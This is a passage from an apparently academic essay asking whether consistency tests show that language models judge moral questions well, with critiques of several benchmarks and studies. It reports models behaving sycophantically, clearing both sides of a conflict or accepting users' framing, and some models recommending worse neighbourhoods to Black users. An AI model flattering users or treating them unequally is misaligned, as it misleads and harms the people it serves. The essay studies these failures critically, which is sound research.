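The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1999) used an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, as a counterexample to the idea that consistency is enough for morality. This Caligula wants to torture people for fun. He makes no factual mistakes, his values don't conflict, and further reflection would never change his mind. He would pass any test that compared his verdicts only with one another, just as the reversed judge passes every invariance test. Unlike the reversed judge, he can also give a valid argument for his verdicts, starting from the premise that other people's pain is worth causing for his amusement.

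Most people conclude that Caligula's judgments are coherent and wrong. Sharon Street, a constructivist, describes him differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* says constructivists believe that there are truths about what people ought to do, but that these truths depend on the standpoint of those who value and choose. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes Street's definition, under which something is a reason for a person to act if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" that person's other judgments about reasons. Caligula's judgment survives this scrutiny, so Street accepts that he has reason to torture people. She adds that people's reasons are as similar as they are because human beings share a nature, and that those reasons might have been different.

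Street also uses the example against anyone who thinks that moral truth is independent of what people value. The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) quotes her as saying that such a person should expect to be one of the "unlucky ones", like Caligula or someone devoted to counting blades of grass, who are hopeless at recognising that truth. There are countless coherent outlooks, and only one could be true. The post replies that tickets in a real lottery have equal chances because of how the draw works, but nobody has to give every moral outlook the same chance of being true. Someone might reasonably think it far more likely that suffering matters than that counting grass does. Whether or not this answers Street, it relies on a moral judgment about which outlooks are plausible, so it does not support the idea that coherence is enough.

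Street's own view seems more promising for the argument from coherence because it makes a judge's other judgments the standard. It would apply to a model only if the model had what she calls a practical point of view, which any creature has if it takes some things to be good or bad, better or worse. If a model has one and its values are coherent, its judgments about its own reasons may be correct. But the doctor who asks it for advice wants to know about the doctor's own reasons, which on Street's definition depend on the doctor's other judgments. A perfectly coherent model with different values could get these wrong every time. To check the model's advice, researchers would have to compare it with what would survive scrutiny from the doctor's standpoint, which is again a reference outside the model.

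They also couldn't assume that the two standpoints are similar. Street explains agreement among people by their shared nature, which a language model doesn't have, though it has learned from a lot of human writing. How close its values are to a particular group's is a question of human-likeness, and answering it requires human data.

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a person at a café who judges that they ought to choose the soup over the salad, and also that they ought to choose the salad over the soup. On Street's constructivist view, two judgments that conflict this directly are not genuine judgments, so the person has no reason to choose either dish. The paper objects that both dishes are nourishing and there is obviously something to be said for each. If Street is right, a model that called the same act permissible and impermissible in one answer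 would have no view on it that researchers could score. A model that gives opposite answers in two separate conversations is a less clear case, because the person in the café is aware of both judgments at once.

Christine Korsgaard's version of constructivism would help the argument from coherence most. She follows Kant in holding that some moral judgments are true from every possible standpoint. If she is right, a fully coherent Caligula is impossible, because anyone who values anything is committed to a morality that forbids torture for fun, and a fully coherent model would have to accept that morality too. This claim is disputed, so a researcher who relied on it would need to defend it. The researcher would also need a much more demanding test than checking whether verdicts change when a dilemma is reworded. The constant judge, which calls every act permissible, would pass that check even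 though, by Korsgaard's standard, it must have made a mistake.

### Reasonableness in place of ground truth

Snoswell and colleagues propose a different way to avoid a disputed answer key. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with some reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' judgments, and 28 tested consistency. Only ten asked whether verdicts were reasonable, in the sense of falling within acceptable bounds. Drawing on Rawls, they argue that reasonable people can disagree about most complicated moral problems, so that ground truth is unattainable "outside of extreme cases". They would rather ask of a model what people in a diverse society ask of one another, which is to be reasonable. A reasonable agent:

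- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range;
- can justify them with adequate reasons;
- is consistent across morally similar situations;
- makes reasonable mistakes.

Comparing a model's answers with one another can test some of its reasoning as well as its consistency. Suppose a model's answer is that the doctor should keep the secret because the patient did not consent to disclosure. Researchers can change the story so that she did consent and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, lack of consent was probably not the model's real reason. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that examined whether a model's stated reasons were its real ones, and they consider such work essential.

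But a test of this kind can't show that a reason is adequate. The coherent Caligula is consistent, and his verdicts follow from reasons he sincerely holds. To call him unreasonable, someone has to judge that torturing people for fun is outside the acceptable range, or that amusement doesn't justify causing pain. Deciding whether a mistake is reasonable also requires judging what the mistake was and how easily a sensible person could have made it.

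A range of acceptable verdicts is still a reference, though a more tolerant one than a single right answer. An accuracy score counts how often a model's verdict matches the answer key, while a reasonableness score counts how often it belongs to *R*(*q*), the set of reasonable verdicts on question *q*. For the doctor's dilemma, *R*(*q*) might contain both "tell the sister" and "keep the secret". Tolerance makes the score less informative. If 180 of the 200 dilemmas in the invented evaluation allow either verdict, the constant judge will score at least 90%. The score is informative only for the other 20, where someone has decided that one of the two verdicts is unreasonable.

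To evaluate moral reasoning, Snoswell and colleagues suggest dividing a justification into steps and comparing a model with expert humans at each one. They also want researchers to build tests around a range of moral theories, because there are many good ones and no definitive way to choose among them. A good answer would identify the relevant features of the case, connect them with reasons, and reach a sensible conclusion by a valid argument. The experts and the theories are both outside normative standards, and judging whether a conclusion is sensible requires one too. Snoswell and colleagues don't claim to have removed every such standard.

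*Discerning What Matters*, which shares its three authors with *Beyond Verdicts* and adds two more, shows what can happen when people who are not experts supply the standard. Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five skills:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case;
- weighing them;
- attaching reasons to them;
- reaching an overall judgment;
- recognising what further information would help.

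Six models, all now outdated, and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 published scenarios. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each skill. GPT-4o did significantly better than the human answers on four of the five skills. For identifying relevant features, raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time (coefficient 0.33). In a second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did worse than people. For the same skill, raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one only about 41% of the time (coefficient −0.35).

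The second experiment suggests that earlier tests made the task too easy by pointing out what mattered. In both experiments, though, "better" means that ordinary raters preferred the answer. In the first, an average of 72% of raters sided with the majority on a given pair of answers, compared with the roughly 64% expected if eight raters chose at random. To conclude that GPT-4o reasons better about morality than the people did, researchers need to assume that the raters can recognise good moral reasoning. Kilov and colleagues included professional philosophers as a comparison group in the second experiment, but still used the raters' preferences to measure skill.

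To decide which verdicts are acceptable, Snoswell and colleagues appeal to the purpose of being reasonable, which is cooperation. As Rawls argued, people can aim to cooperate even if they lack access to moral truth. If an agent's verdicts are acceptable, its reasons genuine and its mistakes understandable, others can predict what it will do and plan around its errors. A researcher can therefore test proposed limits on acceptable verdicts by asking whether people who disagree about morality could go on cooperating with someone who judged in that way. Caligula fails this test because his potential victims have no reason to cooperate with him. A doctor who keeps the patient's secret and one who warns the patient's sister could both pass, if each can explain the decision to the people it affects.

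Cooperation is itself a value, and people disagree about its limits. Members of a society that kept slaves could have cooperated smoothly with one another without considering the slaves, so the test depends on whose cooperation counts. People who consider abortion a grave wrong may also refuse to treat it as a matter of reasonable disagreement. The proposal therefore still requires researchers to defend a moral standard, though far more people could accept that standard than would agree on a verdict for each dilemma.

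## Whether a more consistent model judges better

Passing a consistency test should raise our confidence in a model's judgment only if models that judge well pass more often than models that judge poorly. Similarly, a positive medical test makes a disease more likely only if people who have the disease test positive more often than people who don't.

Suppose 100 models take a consistency test. By some chosen standard, 30 of them judge well, and 27 of those 30 pass. What a pass is worth then depends on how many of the 70 poor judges also pass:

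| Share of poor judges that pass | Number of poor judges that pass | Chance that a model that passes judges well |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 27/48 = 56% |
| 80% | 56 | 27/83 = 33% |
| 90% | 63 | 27/90 = 30% |
| 100% | 70 | 27/97 = 28% |

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

odds of judging well after a pass = odds before × P(pass | good judge) / P(pass | poor judge)

In the top row, a pass raises the chance that a model judges well from 30% to 56%. In the third row, a pass doesn't change that chance, and in the bottom row it lowers it slightly. This last result could happen if every poor judge consistently followed a crude rule while a few good judges were inconsistent on close cases. A failure can be stronger evidence than a pass. In the top row, three good judges and 49 poor ones fail, so a model that fails has only a 6% chance of judging well.

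Consistency scores alone aren't enough to work out these pass rates, because that requires knowing which models judge well. The rates can also change. If developers start training models to pass the test, more poor judges will pass, and passing will be weaker evidence that a model judges well.

Researchers can compare many models to see whether the more consistent ones judge better. They can also make one model more consistent and see whether its judgment improves. These two methods may give different results. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because they are older, but making a child's feet grow would not improve the child's reading.

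### Rewarding a model for good arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, followed one small model, Gemma-4 4B, through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward. The researchers rewarded the model for arguing well about moral dilemmas and hoped it would also judge them better.

The dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties, such as when a man can feed a starving child only by stealing bread. A logic program then kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both, according to the larger model's encoding.

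The small model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories. For each theory it wrote eight answers, then acted as the judge and compared every pair in both orders, making 56 comparisons. If the judge's preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. No person rated these answers, but the researchers did test the untrained judge on pairs of arguments written by people. Among the pairs where its choice didn't depend on the order, it chose the argument that human raters preferred 78.5% of the time.

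They then tested the model on material it had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Conflicts in which the model cleared the narrator, whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables for which the model chose the right moral out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

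Flips fell by more than half, but nothing else clearly improved. The model's replies also sounded more certain. They used "must" and "should" far more often, and the share that gave only indirect or hedged advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

The gain in consistency didn't extend to every task. When the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed when their order was swapped in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

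The researchers also reduced flips without training, by putting four worked examples in the prompt. With randomly chosen examples, the untrained model flipped only 4.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, but by its own scoring it accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of replies. With examples chosen to counter the faults under test, it flipped 2.1% of its verdicts and cleared both sides in only 26.8% of conflicts, but it still accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies. Consistency under reordering therefore improved while the other measures changed a lot, some for the better and some for the worse.

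The study used one model size, and a larger model might behave differently. It also trained each version only once. Its margins of error cover variation among the test questions but not among training runs, so a second run might have given different results. Two further versions, one trained on invented dilemmas and one that also adjusted the model's reasoning before its answer, agreed with the main version. Both kept nearly all of the gain in consistency, and both cleared the two sides of a conflict slightly more often than the main version did.

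### Whether flattery and fables measure moral judgment

The researchers treat the last three measures in the table as tests of validity. The figures for conflicts and framing come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Cheng, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Social Sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng and colleagues' original experiment used Reddit users' verdicts as a human reference. On posts whose narrators those users had found at fault, eight models cleared the narrator in 42% of cases on average.

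The DeepMind study used a later measure, which Klem and Peters (2026) describe in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. The measure pairs each post with a version told by the other party. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that clears both narrators of wrongdoing counts as morally sycophantic.

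Klem and Peters point out that siding with both opponents requires inconsistent moral judgments. The measure therefore also tests consistency, by changing who tells the story. The figure stayed at about 45%, which means that training made the model more consistent when the options changed places but hardly more consistent when the narrator changed. The result is therefore not an example of consistent verdicts being wrong.

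The measure has other weaknesses. A sensible judge might think that neither the teenager nor the mother did anything wrong, but if the only answers are "at fault" and "not at fault", they have to clear both and will count as sycophantic. A model that blamed every narrator would score a perfect 0%. The rate can also depend on how researchers access a model. Klem and Peters found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 43% of conflicts on the company's public website, but in 82.3% through the programming interface that researchers normally use.

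Accepting a user's framing can be a failure of judgment. One user, after nearly being hit by a car while longboarding, asked how to become more fearless. A reply that offers tips treats the fear as the problem, when it may be protecting the user. But many framings are reasonable, and Cheng and colleagues found that people accepted the asker's framing in 60% of their replies to requests for advice. How often a model accepts a user's framing is also hard to measure. When the small Gemma model scored its own replies, the rate rose from 5.2% before training to 7.5% after. When a larger Gemma model scored the same replies, the rate also rose, but from 54.3% to 58.6%.

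The fables come from *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 709 stories has five possible morals, and the correct one is usually the moral the author or translator supplied. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for her promised reward, and the wolf replies that getting her head back unharmed was enough. The correct answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

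The DeepMind researchers describe this as their only benchmark with unambiguously correct normative answers. Marcuzzo and colleagues present it more modestly, as a test of reading and inference, and distinguish it from datasets such as ETHICS that require ethical judgments. They also replaced morals that reflected outdated values. The lower score after training therefore shows only that the model became slightly worse at recognising a fable's conventional moral.

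The study supports the conclusion that training can halve one kind of inconsistency without making a model less sycophantic or better at interpreting fables. This is narrower than its title suggests. Researchers would need to compare the model's moral verdicts with a human or normative reference before and after training to find out whether they improved. The study included 587 dilemmas on which nearly everyone agrees, and the agreed answers could have served as that reference. Flips on these dilemmas fell from 1.2% to 0.7%, but the published results don't show how often the model chose the right act.

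### The price of clean water

Economists have long had to evaluate answers without knowing the correct ones. A clean river has no market price, for example, so they ask people in surveys whether they would vote for a clean-up that raised their taxes, then test whether the answers make sense together. Alexander and Kling (2026) applied this approach to six language models in *Validity Without Ground Truth*.

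The study used a published survey about rivers in the Ohio, Tennessee and upper Mississippi basins. Each model acted as an adviser to a household of four and voted yes or no on policies that would improve water quality in return for a yearly tax over five years. The study combined nine policies, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes. Each of the six models voted ten times on every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes.

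Alexander and Kling defined a policy's value to a model as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes. They then tested three predictions from economic theory:

- **Price:** a higher tax should win fewer yes votes.
- **Scope:** a policy that delivers more should be worth at least as much, and a watershed away from home should be worth less than the local one.
- **Income:** a richer household should be willing to pay more.

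Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the price test, voting yes all 600 times in the first round, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did better, but in five of eight comparisons they valued a large region less than the local watershed inside it. The two newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test that Alexander and Kling could score.

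The new models were coherent, but their dollar values were high. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human means from the original survey, and Terra's about six times. The models also disagreed with each other. For a modest improvement to a watershed away from home, Sonnet 5's votes imply a value of $462 a year and Terra's imply $925, compared with a human mean of $165. If the tax were $700, Terra would usually advise the household to vote yes and Sonnet 5 would usually advise it to vote no, so at most one of them would be giving the right advice. The human means don't establish the right answer either, because people's answers to such surveys are uncertain.

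A model could pass these tests without taking water quality into account. Suppose an adviser recommends paying up to 2% of income for any policy that covers the local watershed and up to 1% for any other. This adviser rejects high taxes, values distant water less and recommends more to richer households. It never values a larger improvement below a smaller one, because it ignores the size of the improvement. It would pass all three tests, and so would an adviser that used a tenth of those percentages. Alexander and Kling raise a similar worry, that a model might apply a fixed share of income discounted for distance. They conclude that passing shows coherence but not correctness.

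Their figures do slightly support a link between coherence and human-likeness. Only four models responded to price clearly enough to yield values for all three improvements to the watershed away from home. Averaged over the three, the values of the two models that had passed every scored test were 3.6 and 5.0 times the human means, compared with 5.5 and 6.6 times for the other two. But four models is a small sample, and the newer ones may simply be better at many things.

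Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of "yes" and "no", so the models that failed by voting yes at nearly every price may have been responding to the position or wording of the options.

### Steady answers and different behaviour

A model may answer questions about its values consistently and still not act on those answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values. As a human baseline for how much rewording normally changes answers, the researchers recruited 150 Americans to answer the original and reworded questions, and kept 144 who passed attention checks.

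Most models changed their answers about as often as people did. Replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark also had little effect, and most models kept at least three-quarters of their answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers. The scores correlated much as they do in people, so models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism.

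Jung and colleagues then tested the models' behaviour by asking for reference letters for men and women, recommendations of neighbourhoods for white and Black people moving to a city, and advice on everyday dilemmas. The models with the lowest racism scores tended to show the largest gaps between the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and Black users. If the questionnaires predicted behaviour, models with high racism scores should have recommended worse neighbourhoods to Black users than to white ones. The relation for sexism was also the reverse of what was expected, and for the five moral values it was weak or negative.

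Jung and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. The model would then answer the questionnaire carefully every time, regardless of how it responds to other requests.

The measure of sexist behaviour is doubtful, however. It compares how often stereotypical words appear in letters about men and women, and its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter that praises "her work" therefore scores as more stereotyped than one that praises "his work". The neighbourhood test is better. Its two requests differ only in the user's race, and it rates each neighbourhood using census data such as income and unemployment.

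The published figures also allow a direct comparison between consistency and behaviour. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. Across the 16 models with usable recommendations, the rank correlation between consistency on the reworded racism questionnaire and the size of the racial gap was 0.76, meaning that more consistent models tended to treat Black users worse relative to white ones. For sexism, the correlation was −0.19, which is close to no relation.

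Consistency probably didn't cause the racial gap. Larger models tended to be more consistent on this questionnaire, and they may also know more about which neighbourhoods are rich or poor. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, showed almost no gap, perhaps because its recommendations were close to random. But someone who chose the most consistent of these models for a landlord's website, expecting it to be the fairest, would probably have chosen badly.

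### Forecasting

In forecasting, consistency seems to be a useful sign of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models about events from after their training data ended, whose outcomes the researchers already knew. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

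They used ten consistency checks, one of which concerns conditional probabilities. If a forecaster gives a politician a 50% chance of being nominated, and a 60% chance of winning the election if nominated, it should give a 30% chance of the politician being nominated and winning. On one set of questions, the correlation between violations of this rule and the Brier score was 0.92, so the forecasters that broke it least were usually the most accurate.

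With all ten checks combined, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and on how the researchers measured inconsistency. The models' error rates on a test of general knowledge were less predictive, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55. But some individual checks were useless. On one set of questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves more about an event and its opposite were, if anything, more accurate.

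Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a closer relation among 15 more recent models. They asked the models for the probabilities that a share's return the next day would fall within various ranges, then calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. One forecast gave 40% and 38.33% to two ranges that didn't overlap, but 81.67% to the two combined. A gambler could guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked by betting on each range and against the combination.

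Ranking the models by guaranteed profit, which measures incoherence, gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the models differed little in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, even though the most incoherent model was about 100 times as incoherent as the least. Andrews and Sarkar add that coherence alone does not guarantee accuracy, because someone who was certain that every share would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

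Consistency has been more useful for comparing forecasters than for improving them. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to reduce the contradictions. This made its forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

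### Why ethics may be different

A forecaster who understands politics poorly may give one probability when a question mentions the winner and an incompatible one when it mentions the loser. Such errors produce contradictions, so poor forecasters often fail consistency checks, and passing them is some evidence of skill. Some moral errors are similar. A model may notice who made a promise, or that someone consented, in one wording of a case and miss it in another. For errors like these, there is good reason to expect more consistent models to judge better.

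Other errors, such as giving too much weight to loyalty, persist across different wordings of a question. A study cited by Paleka and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency under paraphrase on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. This is probably because a model that has learned a misconception repeats it in every wording. Bonagiri and colleagues, who proposed the SaGE measure, also found that consistency and accuracy were independent.

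Training may make consistent moral errors more common. Developers often train models on people's ratings of replies, and Cheng and colleagues found that datasets of such ratings reward sycophantic behaviour. A model trained this way could learn to reassure users whatever they have done, and it would do so just as much when a researcher reordered the answer options.

Forecasts also differ from moral judgments because events eventually settle them. News reports record who won an election, so a model can learn from its training text which kinds of prediction come true. The same text contains many conflicting moral outlooks, each fairly coherent. Nokhiz and colleagues separate whether a model applies one moral framework coherently from which framework it should adopt. Forecasters don't face an equivalent of the second question, because people with rival theories of politics can still agree on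 who won.

Andrews and Sarkar could calculate the correlation of 0.91 in the stock-market study only because they could look up what happened to the shares. Researchers could run a similar test of moral judgment using cases on which nearly everyone agrees. They would measure how often each of, say, 50 models changed its verdict when a case was reworded, and how often its verdict was wrong. If the two were closely related, consistency would be reasonable evidence of good judgment in other cases where models go wrong through carelessness. It would be much weaker evidence of good judgment about abortion or assisted dying, where people who have read the question carefully still disagree.

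## How papers move from consistency to human-likeness or correctness

A researcher can measure consistency correctly and still report it as something more. The claim usually grows gradually between the formula in the methods section and the summary at the top of the paper, and each step can seem harmless. Recent papers show five such steps:

- A measured quantity gets a moral name.
- Researchers begin to call a model-generated reference the truth.
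- They don't mention that they had no human answers to compare with.
- They check one part of the method with people and treat the whole as checked.
- They argue that because nobody agrees on the right answers, consistency can stand for quality.

In the invented evaluation, Model A kept its verdict on 93% of the reworded dilemmas and matched Model B's labels on 90%. Researchers could call the first figure "moral robustness" and the second "accuracy". They could also leave out the panel, ask two people to confirm that 50 of the rewordings kept their meaning, and add that ethics has no answer key. Their abstract could then describe Model A as a robust and accurate moral reasoner, validated by people. Every number would be correct, but nobody would have compared Model A's verdicts with a person's or with a moral standard.

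### A similarity score called reasoning

In *The Moral Consistency Pipeline*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025) describe a program that writes ethical prompts, sends them to language models and scores the replies, all "without external supervision". They ran it on GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek with 500 prompts about fairness, privacy, transparency, coercion and alignment. The program scores each reply for lexical integrity (roughly, neutral and unbiased wording), semantic safety (lower for more toxic replies) and reasoning coherence.

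Jamshidi and colleagues describe reasoning coherence as a measure of "logical consistency and causal validity". The formula is much simpler:

reasoning coherence = cos(φ(*p*), φ(*r*))

Here *p* is the prompt, *r* is the reply, and φ turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The cosine is close to 1 when the two lists are alike, so the score measures how closely a reply resembles its prompt. A program that copied the prompt word for word would get a perfect score for reasoning coherence. Suppose the prompt asks whether an employer may secretly read staff emails. The replies "An employer may secretly read staff emails" and "An employer may not secretly read staff emails" would probably get almost the same score, because both stay close to the prompt.

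A weighted sum then combines the three scores:

composite = 0.3 × lexical integrity + 0.35 × semantic safety + 0.35 × reasoning coherence

Jamshidi and colleagues treat the composite as the reply's "ethical score". They found a correlation of 0.84 between the two models' ethical scores across prompts and took it as evidence of "substantial coherence in shared moral judgments across prompts". But the composite does not record moral judgments. Both models answered the same prompts, and some prompts invite harsher language or longer digressions than others, so the scores could be correlated even if the models gave opposite verdicts every time.

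The main result in the abstract is a correlation of −0.81 between the ethical score and toxicity, from which Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that "moral coherence suppresses linguistic harm". But toxicity lowers the ethical score by definition, so the formula itself produces some negative correlation. How much is hard to work out because the printed formula doesn't fit the reported scores. It gives a reply with zero toxicity a semantic safety of 0.5, which limits the ethical score to 0.825 unless toxicity can be negative, but the highest reported scores are 0.94 for GPT-4-Turbo and 1.00 for DeepSeek.

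The paper also reports "moral consistency above 92%" for both models. Jamshidi and colleagues calculated this figure by subtracting the standard deviation of each model's ethical scores from 1. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't be much above 0.5, and the figure can't fall much below 50% for any model. It measures how little the scores vary from one prompt to another. The paper reports no comparison of a model's verdicts on two versions of the same question, so it doesn't measure consistency as the rest of the literature uses the term.

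Jamshidi and colleagues also infer "an internal parallel inference channel for ethics" from the near-zero correlation (−0.06) between the ethical score and how long a model took to reply. But their design kept response times between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds, which left little variation for the score to correlate with. Even with more variation, a correlation near zero would not show how a model processes moral questions.

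No person rated any of the replies. Jamshidi and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because the program can run continuously without an annotated dataset, and they don't list it among the study's limitations. On the most favourable reading, they have built an automatic monitor that could alert developers, without human labels, if a model's replies suddenly became more toxic or stopped addressing the prompt. They are also somewhat cautious about the correlation of 0.84, writing that the models "likely converge toward similar ethical baselines" while their reasoning may differ. But even that weaker conclusion requires someone to read the replies and find out what the models judged.

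Moral names can also make different measurements look alike. Jamshidi and colleagues use ECI for a model's average composite score, which they call "global ethical consistency". In *TrolleyBench*, a benchmark of moral dilemmas with follow-up questions, ECI stands for "Ethical Consistency Index" and reflects contradictions between a model's answers. A polite model that often contradicted itself could have a high ECI by the first definition and a low one by the second. A name can also exaggerate a failure. Nokhiz and colleagues write of "epistemic instability", although some of their prompts were about different acts.

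### Overturning Reddit's verdicts

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, start with human judgments but let a language model decide how much each one counts. They object to majority voting because it can bury a well-argued minority opinion. Their material is the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and their method has four steps:

1. GPT-5.1 reads each comment that directly answers a post and records whether, according to the comment, the narrator caused harm, intended it, showed empathy or apologised.
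2. GPT-5.1 also rates the comment from 1 to 5 for justification, deliberation, ethical grounding, fairness and lack of bias.
3. A solver, which is a program that searches for the best assignment of true and false, decides the four facts about the narrator.
4. Fixed rules turn the four facts into a verdict.

The ratings determine a comment's weight. For harm and intent, the weight is:

(justification + deliberation) × lack of bias

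For empathy and apology, it is:

(ethical grounding + fairness) × lack of bias

Weights therefore range from 2 to 50. The solver chooses the four facts to minimize the total weight of the comments they contradict.

The solver in Munir and colleagues' design has no logical conflict to resolve, although they write that formal solvers "enforce logical soundness". Each claim in a comment concerns only one of the four facts, such as harm or intent, and no rule connects the facts, so every combination of them is allowed. The best solution is therefore a separate weighted majority vote on each fact, with the weights set by GPT-5.1. In the paper's own illustration, the solver favours one expert comment of weight 50 over ten poor ones of weight 5 each, but those two sides are tied.

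Under the rules, the narrator is not at fault if there was no harm, and is at fault if the harm was intentional. If the harm was accidental, nobody is at fault if the narrator showed empathy or apologised, and everybody is at fault otherwise. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that these last two verdicts are doubtful, because the method never examines what the other party did.

### What the 62% and the 86% support

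The solver's verdict differed from Reddit's on 372 of 600 posts, or 62%. The forum takes its verdict from the highest-scoring comment. Munir and colleagues call this the majority verdict, but most commenters may have disagreed with it.

They also selected the 600 posts for being divisive. Their selection formula admits a post only if its most common verdict appears in at most about 80% of the comments, or about 68% if the comments contain only "at fault" and "not at fault". On such posts, a plain count of the comments' own verdicts might also often differ from the top comment. Munir and colleagues don't report such a count, so we can't tell from the 62% how much difference the weighting by quality made.

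Most of the changes went from "not at fault" to "at fault". Munir and colleagues suggest that better commenters notice what narrators leave out, and that popular comments tend to repeat early support for the narrator. Both explanations are plausible, but the rules could also contribute to the shift. For example, a commenter might write that the narrator deliberately embarrassed a bully and was right to do it. If GPT-5.1 records harm and intent, the comment counts towards "at fault", even though the commenter thinks the opposite. The rules are supposed to apply only to unjustified harm, so the outcome depends on whether GPT-5.1 classifies the harm as justified. The verdicts would also shift towards "at fault" if GPT-5.1 tended to rate stern comments as better argued.

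People checked the method at two points. Reviewers judged whether GPT-5.1's record and ratings fitted the text for 400 comments, and accepted 81%. This supports the claim that GPT-5.1 usually summarises comments acceptably, but it doesn't test the formula for the weights or the rules for reaching a verdict.

In the second check, three reviewers gave verdicts on 50 posts without knowing Reddit's verdict or the solver's four facts, and they agreed with the solver on 43 (86%). Munir and colleagues list "single reviews per post" as a limitation, so the reviewers seem to have divided the posts among themselves. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 74% to 93%, but it doesn't account for whether a different reviewer would have given the same verdict.

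Agreement of 86% is also high for posts that divided Reddit so evenly. A reviewer who judged like a randomly chosen commenter would match any fixed verdict at most about 80% of the time, and usually less. The three reviewers, whom Munir and colleagues describe as relatively homogeneous, may think more alike than Reddit users do. They may also have seen the solver's verdict before giving their own, which the description of the check doesn't rule out.

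Still, the second check gives the method some support. If the solver had changed the same share of verdicts among these 50 posts as among the 600, it would have changed 31. The reviewers disagreed with the solver on only seven posts, so they would have agreed with Reddit's top comment on at most 26 (the 19 unchanged verdicts and those seven), compared with 43 for the solver. That would be good evidence that the solver's verdicts are closer to these reviewers' opinions, provided that the reviewers judged independently and the 50 posts were typical.

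The reviewers' agreement would not show that the solver's verdicts are right. When Munir and colleagues report the result, they say that the reviewers are not a "bias-free normative ground truth" and that their agreement is only a "consistency check". In the introduction, however, they write that their results reveal "a stricter, more principled moral ground truth" hidden by noise in the crowd's verdicts. The stricter verdicts came from GPT-5.1's weights and the researchers' own rules. Calling them more principled would require defending those rules as a moral standard, or having people with relevant expertise compare the old and new verdicts.

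One changed verdict shows what such a comparison would involve. The narrator called an autistic person a "creep" and slammed a door. Many commenters excused this because the narrator's sister had been intrusive, but the solver's verdict was that the narrator was at fault, because comments that stressed the person's autism had more weight. A reader may well agree with the new verdict, but their reason would be a belief about how people ought to treat someone with autism, and the total weight of the comments can't establish whether that belief is right.

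### Stable choices in a video game

The same growth in claims can happen in a paper that has a normative reference for some of its measures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ABHBench*, tested 12 models on scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player controls androids. Three of the researchers rated the available options for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation. A separate measure, Stability, shows how little a model's choices depend on the order of the options:

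Stability = 1 − average of *V*

*V* measures how strongly the order is associated with the choice in a scene, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). All the models scored between 0.925 and 0.988.

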